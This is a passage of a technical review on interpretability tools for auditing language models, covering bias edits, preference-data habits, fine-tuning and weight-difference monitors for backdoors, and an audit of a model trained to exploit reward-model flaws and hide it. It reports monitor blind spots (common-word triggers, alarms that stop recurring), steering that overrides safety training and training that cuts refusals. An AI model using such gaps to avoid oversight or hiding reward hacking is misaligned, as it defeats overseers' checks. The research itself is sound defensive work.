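With h = (2, 1), u = (0.6, 0.8) and group averages of 0 and 2, b is 1 and the new activation is (1.4, 0.2), which scores 1. Ordinary ablation would set the score to 0, and in early tests this stopped Gemma 3 models from giving valid answers. Moving to the midpoint can be much less disruptive. If the groups average 9 and 11, ablation moves a typical activation by about 10, while setting the score to the midpoint moves it by about 1.

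On four open models, the edit reduced gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. MMLU accuracy fell by 0.1 to 1.1 points on three of the models and by 3.7 points on Gemma 3 12B.

The edit also worked where deleting words would have been difficult. In another test, researchers added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised CVs. Models favoured candidates from Howard University and Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory. The colleges may differ in other ways, but editing the race direction greatly reduced the bias, even though the data used to find that direction didn't signal race through colleges.

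This method is supervised with respect to the cue, because the synthetic scenarios had race and gender labels, but it needed no labelled CVs and no labels for who deserved an interview. The study therefore supports the view that developers can often create the missing data. It is less clear whether editing activations is the best way to use such data, because Karvonen and Marks compared the edit only with prompts. Fine-tuning a model to give the same answer whatever the candidate's race or gender might also have worked. An edit also may not transfer to new prompts. Nguyen and Tan, whose earlier work Karvonen and Marks cite, roughly halved racial bias by editing activations but found that the edit transferred poorly between prompt templates.

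### Unintended lessons in preference data

The researchers who proposed word deletion wanted tests on cues that matter more for safety, such as flattery in models trained on human preferences. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied problems of this kind in Dolci, a public dataset for training chat models. It includes about 260,000 pairs of responses, with one in each pair marked as preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model to make the preferred response more probable relative to the other. The labels don't include the reason for the preference, so the model can pick up any habit the preferred responses happen to share.

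To find such habits before training, the researchers used an autoencoder with about 65,000 latents, trained on general text and conversations. They combined latents that tend to be active together into 814 clusters. They then grouped the response pairs by topic without using the preference labels, which would have built the differences they were looking for into the groups. For each topic, they tested whether any cluster was more strongly associated with the preferred responses than in the rest of the data. This comparison removes general effects, such as preferred responses being longer.

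Across clusters, the predictions explained 90% of the variation in how much the model's responses changed after DPO. A second version, which started from the type of prompt, explained 58%. The procedure needs the preference labels but no labels for any particular habit.

Some of the habits were plainly unintended. In part of the data, the preferred response complied with an unsafe request, and DPO made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. In other pairs, the preferred response flattered people's ideas about physics or gave links on sensitive topics. The trained model made up most of the links it gave.

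### Correcting the training signal

Bhalla and colleagues compared each correction with two baselines: the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the same model after ordinary DPO. The corrected versions differed only in the DPO stage. Some corrections removed examples or tokens that showed the unwanted habit, and others steered the model during training or changed its reward. One form of correction that they derive changes the loss on each pair to

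−log σ(βΔ + λA),

where σ is the function that logistic regression uses to turn a score into a probability. Δ is how much training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the other, and A is how much more strongly the preferred response shows the habit. The constants β and λ set the strength of the two terms.

A pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 − σ(βΔ + λA). At the start Δ is zero, so without the correction this factor is 0.5 for every pair. With the correction, it falls to 0.12 if the chosen response shows the habit more strongly and λA is 2. It rises to 0.88 if the rejected response shows it more strongly and λA is −2. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs whose preference the habit can't explain.

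The most direct comparison between latents and supervised directions used five formatting habits: bold text, tables, emoji, dashes and horizontal lines. Changing the reward and removing tokens worked best overall, moving the habits back towards their pre-DPO levels with little loss of general ability. Corrections based on linear probes reduced all five habits even when they targeted only one, because the probes detected elaborate formatting in general. Corrections based on latents affected the other habits less, but also reduced formatting less overall. The researchers suspect that the autoencoder had split each habit among several latents, so choosing only a few missed part of it.

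A developer who wants to remove emoji but keep tables might therefore prefer latents, while a developer who wants plainer text in general would be better served by supervised probes. But formatting, like gendered pronouns, is easy to find without looking inside a model. Bhalla and colleagues measured these habits with a text search. The same search could have scored the training data, but they don't list it among the methods they compared.

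The tests on harmful requests used four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Changing the reward was the only correction that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing refusals of harmless ones. A larger λ strengthened the effect, so developers could make a model safer than it was before DPO instead of only preventing the damage.

The correction doesn't require latents. In a separate test, the researchers planted habits in 5% of the training data, such as working the word "goblin" into answers. They corrected these using the difference in means between synthetic responses with and without the habit, which generally worked. Developers can therefore use an autoencoder to help find a problem, then fix it with a supervised direction.

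The corrections worked less well on narrow habits that the autoencoder had found. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce flattery about physics, questionable fan fiction, recognition of benchmark questions and made-up links. Even the best correction reduced only the made-up links by a statistically significant amount. The models already had a strong tendency to flatter before DPO, and a larger λ lowered their general ability without reducing flattery much. The researchers suggest that the preference data contained too few clear examples of flattery for the correction to work on. Finding the flattery was therefore not enough to remove it, although flattery is close to the most important case in Marks's argument, a model that tells people what they already believe.

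## Finding features nobody has named

Bhalla and colleagues found made-up links and other unwanted patterns in preference data without specifying them beforehand. A supervised probe can't do this directly, because people must name a property before they can label examples of it. Labels can still help indirectly if they record an outcome instead of the unknown property. For example, researchers who don't know what makes people click on a headline can count the clicks, train a model to predict them, and try to work out what the model relies on.

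A label-free method therefore has to compete with other ways of producing candidates. Researchers can show examples to a language model and ask what distinguishes them. They can search the data by keyword, or by meaning using embeddings, which are vectors that represent whole texts. They can group similar texts by clustering or with a topic model and describe each group. Once a candidate has a name, researchers can test it with ordinary labelled data.

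### Known and unknown concepts

Sparse autoencoders have mostly done worse than linear probes at detection and worse than prompting and fine-tuning at steering. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that these results all concern known concepts, which someone specifies at the start. They think autoencoders are much better at discovering unknown concepts, which the analysis has to find. An unknown concept in this sense may still be a familiar one. For example, a researcher knows what surprise is but may not know that it predicts clicks.

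One reason for the difference is that an unreliable latent can still help with discovery. The living-room latent was a poor detector because it missed French text, but its description would still have suggested living rooms as a candidate feature. Researchers could then check that candidate by having people or a language model mark which texts mention living rooms, without using the latent again.

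Peng, Movva and colleagues also cite a study in which a language model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which suggested that the model had selected the rhyme in advance. Experiments that changed the activations supported this interpretation. The researchers found the latent without having to guess the word and train a probe for it.

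The paper doesn't rule out that autoencoders could become competitive on known concepts. Its distinction between working with known concepts and discovering new ones fits the published results, but the two groups of studies used different baselines. On known concepts, autoencoders lost to strong supervised methods, so their successes at discovery mean little unless they also beat strong methods for generating candidate concepts.

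### Generating hypotheses from text

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, made such a comparison. Several of them also wrote the position paper. Their method, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts that predict an outcome:

1. Train an autoencoder with roughly a thousand latents on the embeddings of the texts, without labels.
2. Fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty that sets most weights to zero. Adjust the penalty until 20 latents remain.
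3. Have GPT-4o write three descriptions of each latent, based on texts that activate it strongly and weakly. Keep the description that best predicts which texts are which.

Step 2 uses labels for the outcome, so only the list of candidates is label-free.

A description can be less predictive than its latent. Let S be the difference in the average outcome between texts with and without a feature, where outcomes lie between 0 and 1. Movva and colleagues prove that

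S(description) ≥ S(latent) − (1 − m)/q.

Here m measures how well the description and the latent agree. It is the lower of two shares: the texts fitting the description that activate the latent, and the texts activating the latent that fit the description. The value q is the share of texts that don't activate the latent or the share that don't fit the description, whichever is lower. Suppose m is 0.9, 10% of texts activate the latent and 10% fit the description, so q is 0.9. If S(latent) is 0.20, the description has an S of at least 0.20 − 0.1/0.9, or about 0.09. If m is 0.8 instead, the bound is negative and guarantees nothing.

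The researchers compared HypotheSAEs with three other methods. NLParam, the closest supervised counterpart, trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units. HypoGeniC shows a language model labelled examples and asks for hypotheses. BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses per dataset, and GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts fitted each one. The table shows how many hypotheses still predicted the outcome in a regression on all 20, after correcting for the number of tests.

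| Method | Clicks on headlines | Restaurant ratings | Party of speakers in Congress | Total out of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC trained on at most 20,000 texts because of their cost, while HypotheSAEs used all 200,000 restaurant reviews. But on headlines every method had the same 8,800 training examples, and HypotheSAEs still led NLParam by 15 to 5. This is good evidence that features learned without labels can provide better candidates than features trained to predict the outcome.

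The total of 45 is higher than the number of separate discoveries. Six of the 15 confirmed hypotheses about restaurants are variations on bad service or rude staff. With 10,000 held-out reviews, even near-duplicates can each reach statistical significance. HypoGeniC's hypotheses also predicted the ratings slightly better than those of HypotheSAEs, although the strongest ones, such as disappointment with the overall experience, mostly restate the rating. In a separate test on congressional bills with known topics, descriptions from BERTopic, a clustering method, matched the true topics more closely than those from HypotheSAEs, so clustering may be enough if the unknown feature is a topic.

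HypotheSAEs added to what researchers already knew. A published list of 300 phrases typical of each party predicted speakers' parties with an AUROC of 0.61. Adding 33 confirmed hypotheses from a larger run raised this to 0.74. On headlines, five hypotheses that an earlier study found with a language model reached 0.59, and adding the 15 from HypotheSAEs raised this to 0.70.

A confirmed hypothesis may still be misleading. The phrase "I ask unanimous consent" predicted that a speaker was Republican, but Republicans controlled Congress at the time, and the majority party handles more of the procedure. The phrase may therefore indicate that the speaker is in the majority, whichever party that is. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses such problems by making the regression in step 2 account for other variables that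 researchers specify, which only helps with confounders somebody has thought of.

The outcome can also be which model wrote a text. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared several chat models' responses this way and found, for instance, that GPT-OSS-120B put information in tables more often than a Qwen model did. An earlier post on the project reports that Grok 4 was more careful than other leading models to state its assumptions.

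### Activation differences after fine-tuning

Developers often release a fine-tuned model without its training data, so users don't know what changed. If the original model is also available, researchers can compare the two.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they compute the average difference

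d = average of (h_tuned − h_original)

at a middle layer. They then find which words d promotes, and steer the fine-tuned model with it. One model had learned from risky financial advice. When the researchers steered it with d and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about high-growth stocks instead. The web texts had nothing to do with finance.

To test whether such clues are useful, the researchers gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The 33 test models included some that had learned false facts and one that had acquired a preference for cats from training on sequences of numbers. Another language model, which was given the true purpose, graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the answer captured the broad idea, and a grade of 4 or more required specific details.

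| Agent | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|
| With activation differences, no questions to the models | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Without them, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the differences was more than twice as successful at finding the broad purpose, while asking a tenth as many questions. But the advantage depends on narrow training data. Every fine-tuning text shared a theme, so the model could reduce its loss by representing that theme all the time. When the researchers undid the change along d, the models predicted the fine-tuning texts less well. Two of the three models tested this way also predicted unrelated text better, a sign of overfitting.

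Adding one unrelated text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. When there were equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method is good at exposing narrow fine-tuning, but a developer who wanted to hide the purpose of the training could easily weaken the traces.

### Weight differences

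Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, look for changes in the weights instead, which requires no texts. If fine-tuning changes a weight matrix by ΔW, the output for an input a changes by

ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

This is the singular value decomposition. The v's are perpendicular unit vectors, as are the u's, and the σ's are ordered from largest to smallest. So u₁ is the direction in which fine-tuning can change the output most. The researchers keep the first 20 u's from each of two matrices per layer, which gives 40 directions per layer.

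They then monitor the model in use. For each direction, they record the highest and lowest cosine similarity with any activation so far, and flag an input if any of its tokens falls outside that range. If all inputs are ordinary, the chance that the newest of n inputs sets a new high or low on a given direction is at most about 2/n. With t directions, the false-alarm rate is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the bound falls below 1% after 256,000 inputs.

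The main tests used backdoored models, which comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a secret trigger. Other tests used models that had undergone unlearning, and the monitor was supposed to flag questions about the removed content.

| Fine-tuning | Completions flagged | False alarms on ordinary chats |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoor by LoRA, four types of trigger | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| Backdoor by LoRA, a fifth type | 66.7% | 0.24% |
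| Backdoor by full fine-tuning, three types | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Backdoor by reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Unlearning of Harry Potter | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Unlearning of hazardous knowledge (RMU) | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Rerouting of activations on harmful content | 95.4% | 0.90% |

The method was bad at detecting the fifth type of trigger, which used words such as "2024" and "OpenAI". Zhong and Raghunathan think this was because these words were common in the ordinary chats that set the normal range. Detection was much better with different words. The range also widens after each alarm, so a second attack like the first may not set off another alarm, and someone has to act on the first one.

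The monitor caught at least 98.7% of attacks on five models that had been given backdoors through reinforcement learning. BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's outputs, caught 0.3% to 32% at a false-alarm rate of 2%. The researchers had no supervised baseline, since a defender wouldn't have examples with the trigger. When they tried PCA on one model's activations, it separated the triggered prompts if the data included 313 of them, but not if it included only ten. Contrast pairs like those in Anthropic's backdoor experiment mainly separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

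The directions can also reveal what developers trained a model to do. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million chats through three popular models and had GPT-5.1 describe the chats with the most extreme values on each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with one in OLMo and two in Llama. In a follow-up test on 50 prompts, Qwen used emoji in 50% of its responses, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. But none of the descriptions for OLMo mentioned politics, although about 2% to 4% of its fine-tuning data was political. The method also can't reveal a backdoor unless one of the chats contains the trigger.

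### Steering vectors that maximise change

Researchers can look for unknown behaviour in a single model by searching for small edits with large effects. Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, add a vector v to an early layer and measure how much the activations at a later layer change. In its simplest form, the method chooses v to maximise

Σ ‖zₜ(v) − zₜ(0)‖², with the length of v fixed at R.

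Here zₜ(v) is the later activation at token t when v is added, and zₜ(0) is the activation without it. The objective does not specify a behaviour and needs no labels.

Suppose the layers in between doubled the first number in v and halved the second. With R = 1, the vector (1, 0) would change the later activation by 2 and (0, 1) would change it by only 0.5, so the method would choose (1, 0). Real layers aren't linear, so the search can end at many different vectors, depending on its random starting point. Researchers run the search repeatedly, often requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones, and read the steered model's output.

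Researchers have to tune the strength, R, as they do with other steering vectors. Adding random vectors of the same length usually changed only the wording of the answer. The paper infers that a vector with an unusually large effect must lie along a direction that later layers use.

In one test, a vector trained on a single arithmetic question made a small Qwen model work through problems step by step, and accuracy on other questions of the same kind rose from 11% to 63%. The method found this behaviour without anyone first suspecting that it would help, although a person still had to recognise which vector was useful. Someone who already suspected it could have asked for step-by-step working in the prompt.

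Finding unnamed features can require sorting through many vectors. Of 32 vectors trained on one prompt for a larger chat model, most only changed the wording of its answer. Two made it treat questions such as "How do I mine for diamonds?" as being about a fantasy game, and others overrode its safety training. The method also found simple backdoors but missed some subtler ones.

### An audit with a hidden objective

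*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), provides the most realistic test of discovery. The researchers trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about 52 flaws in the reward models that score chatbots' responses during training, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the flaws and to hide this. The model also began to exploit the other five, so it had learned a general tendency to do whatever the documents said reward models favour.

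Four teams who knew none of this investigated the model.

| Team | Access | Researcher-hours until the discovery | What led to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | 1.5 | A latent for flaws in reward models |
| 2 | Weights, training data, autoencoders | 31 | Odd behaviour, then the same kind of latent |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no autoencoders | 10 | Hints from the model, then keyword search |
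| 4 | Questions to the model only | Not found after more than 70 | – |

The researcher on team 1 entered the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which latents activated. One latent led to the invented documents, which made up only one in 10,000 of the training texts. Team 3 started the model's answers with words that suggested private notes. The answers mentioned reward models and an Oxford study, which gave the team keywords to search for.

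Team 1's time of 90 minutes exaggerates the benefit of autoencoders. Teams 1 and 2 began as a single team, which the organisers split after one member found the answer. The 90 minutes is therefore the fastest member's time, and the rest of the original team took longer than the team without autoencoders.

The organisers later searched the training data for texts with embeddings similar to some of the teams' prompts, and found the same documents that the latents had revealed. They conclude that this simpler search could have replaced the autoencoder in the fastest team's solution. On other prompts, autoencoders succeeded where the search failed. The search also requires the training data and a rough idea of what to look for, though in this case "concerning behaviors" was specific enough.

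The task was easier than finding a tendency that emerged from many unrelated examples, because the documents stated the key information outright. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) has since released an open copy of the model so others can test methods on it. Anthropic researchers had AI agents play the same game in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, and both interpretability tools and search by meaning were key to the agents' success.

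Newer tools produce their findings directly as text. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes training Claude to explain its own activations. The explanations helped researchers find the training data that had made an early model prone to answering English questions in other languages.

### Whether another autoencoder would find the same latents

If a discovered latent reflects something real in the model, a second autoencoder should find it too. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) recount earlier work in which autoencoders trained on the same data with different random starting values learned substantially different latents. Their own experiments varied the amount of data. For one design on Gemma 2 2B, only 2% of the latents learned from 5 million tokens closely matched those learned from 500 million, compared with 29%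 of the latents learned from 50 million. The autoencoders trained on less data were nearly as good at reconstruction, so good reconstruction doesn't show that individual latents are reproducible.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more optimistic in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from a fixed set of features, and prove that larger autoencoders should then recover more of them, starting with the most common. Suppose someone sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. Describing a tree on its own would then need an extra word meaning "without the pavement", so separate words are more efficient. Autoencoders face a similar pressure to learn the separate features.

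The tests used two embedding models and autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,000 had matches in all five larger dictionaries. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% of PCA directions.

These results are compatible with those of Ghosh and colleagues if common features are reproducible and rare ones are not. Common features would be enough to answer many questions about text, but an auditor is often looking for something rare. To avoid relying on latents that aren't reproducible, auditors can train several autoencoders and trust a latent more if it appears in most of them. Reproducibility matters less for a hypothesis about text, because researchers can test the latent's description on new data.

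### Whether a discovery concerns the model or the text

Autoencoders also find latents with readable descriptions in networks with random weights, whose activations still carry some information about the words in a text. A latent for the Byzantine Empire may therefore show only that some texts mention Constantinople. This doesn't matter for studying the texts, but anyone studying the model should repeat the analysis on a network with random weights, as they would with probes.

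Even a reproducible latent in a trained model may not affect the model's behaviour. Guo and colleagues also compared the effect that a linear probe predicted for each latent with the measured effect of a small steering step. For latents chosen by the size of the probe's coefficients, the prediction was typically more than 100 times too large. Researchers therefore have to edit the latent and see whether the behaviour changes.

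The same applies to hypotheses about the world. The website behind the headline data randomly showed readers different headlines for the same article, so differences in clicks come from the headlines. But a headline that mentions surprise may also be shorter or more personal than the other headline. To find out whether mentioning surprise attracts readers, researchers would have to write pairs of headlines that differ in little else.
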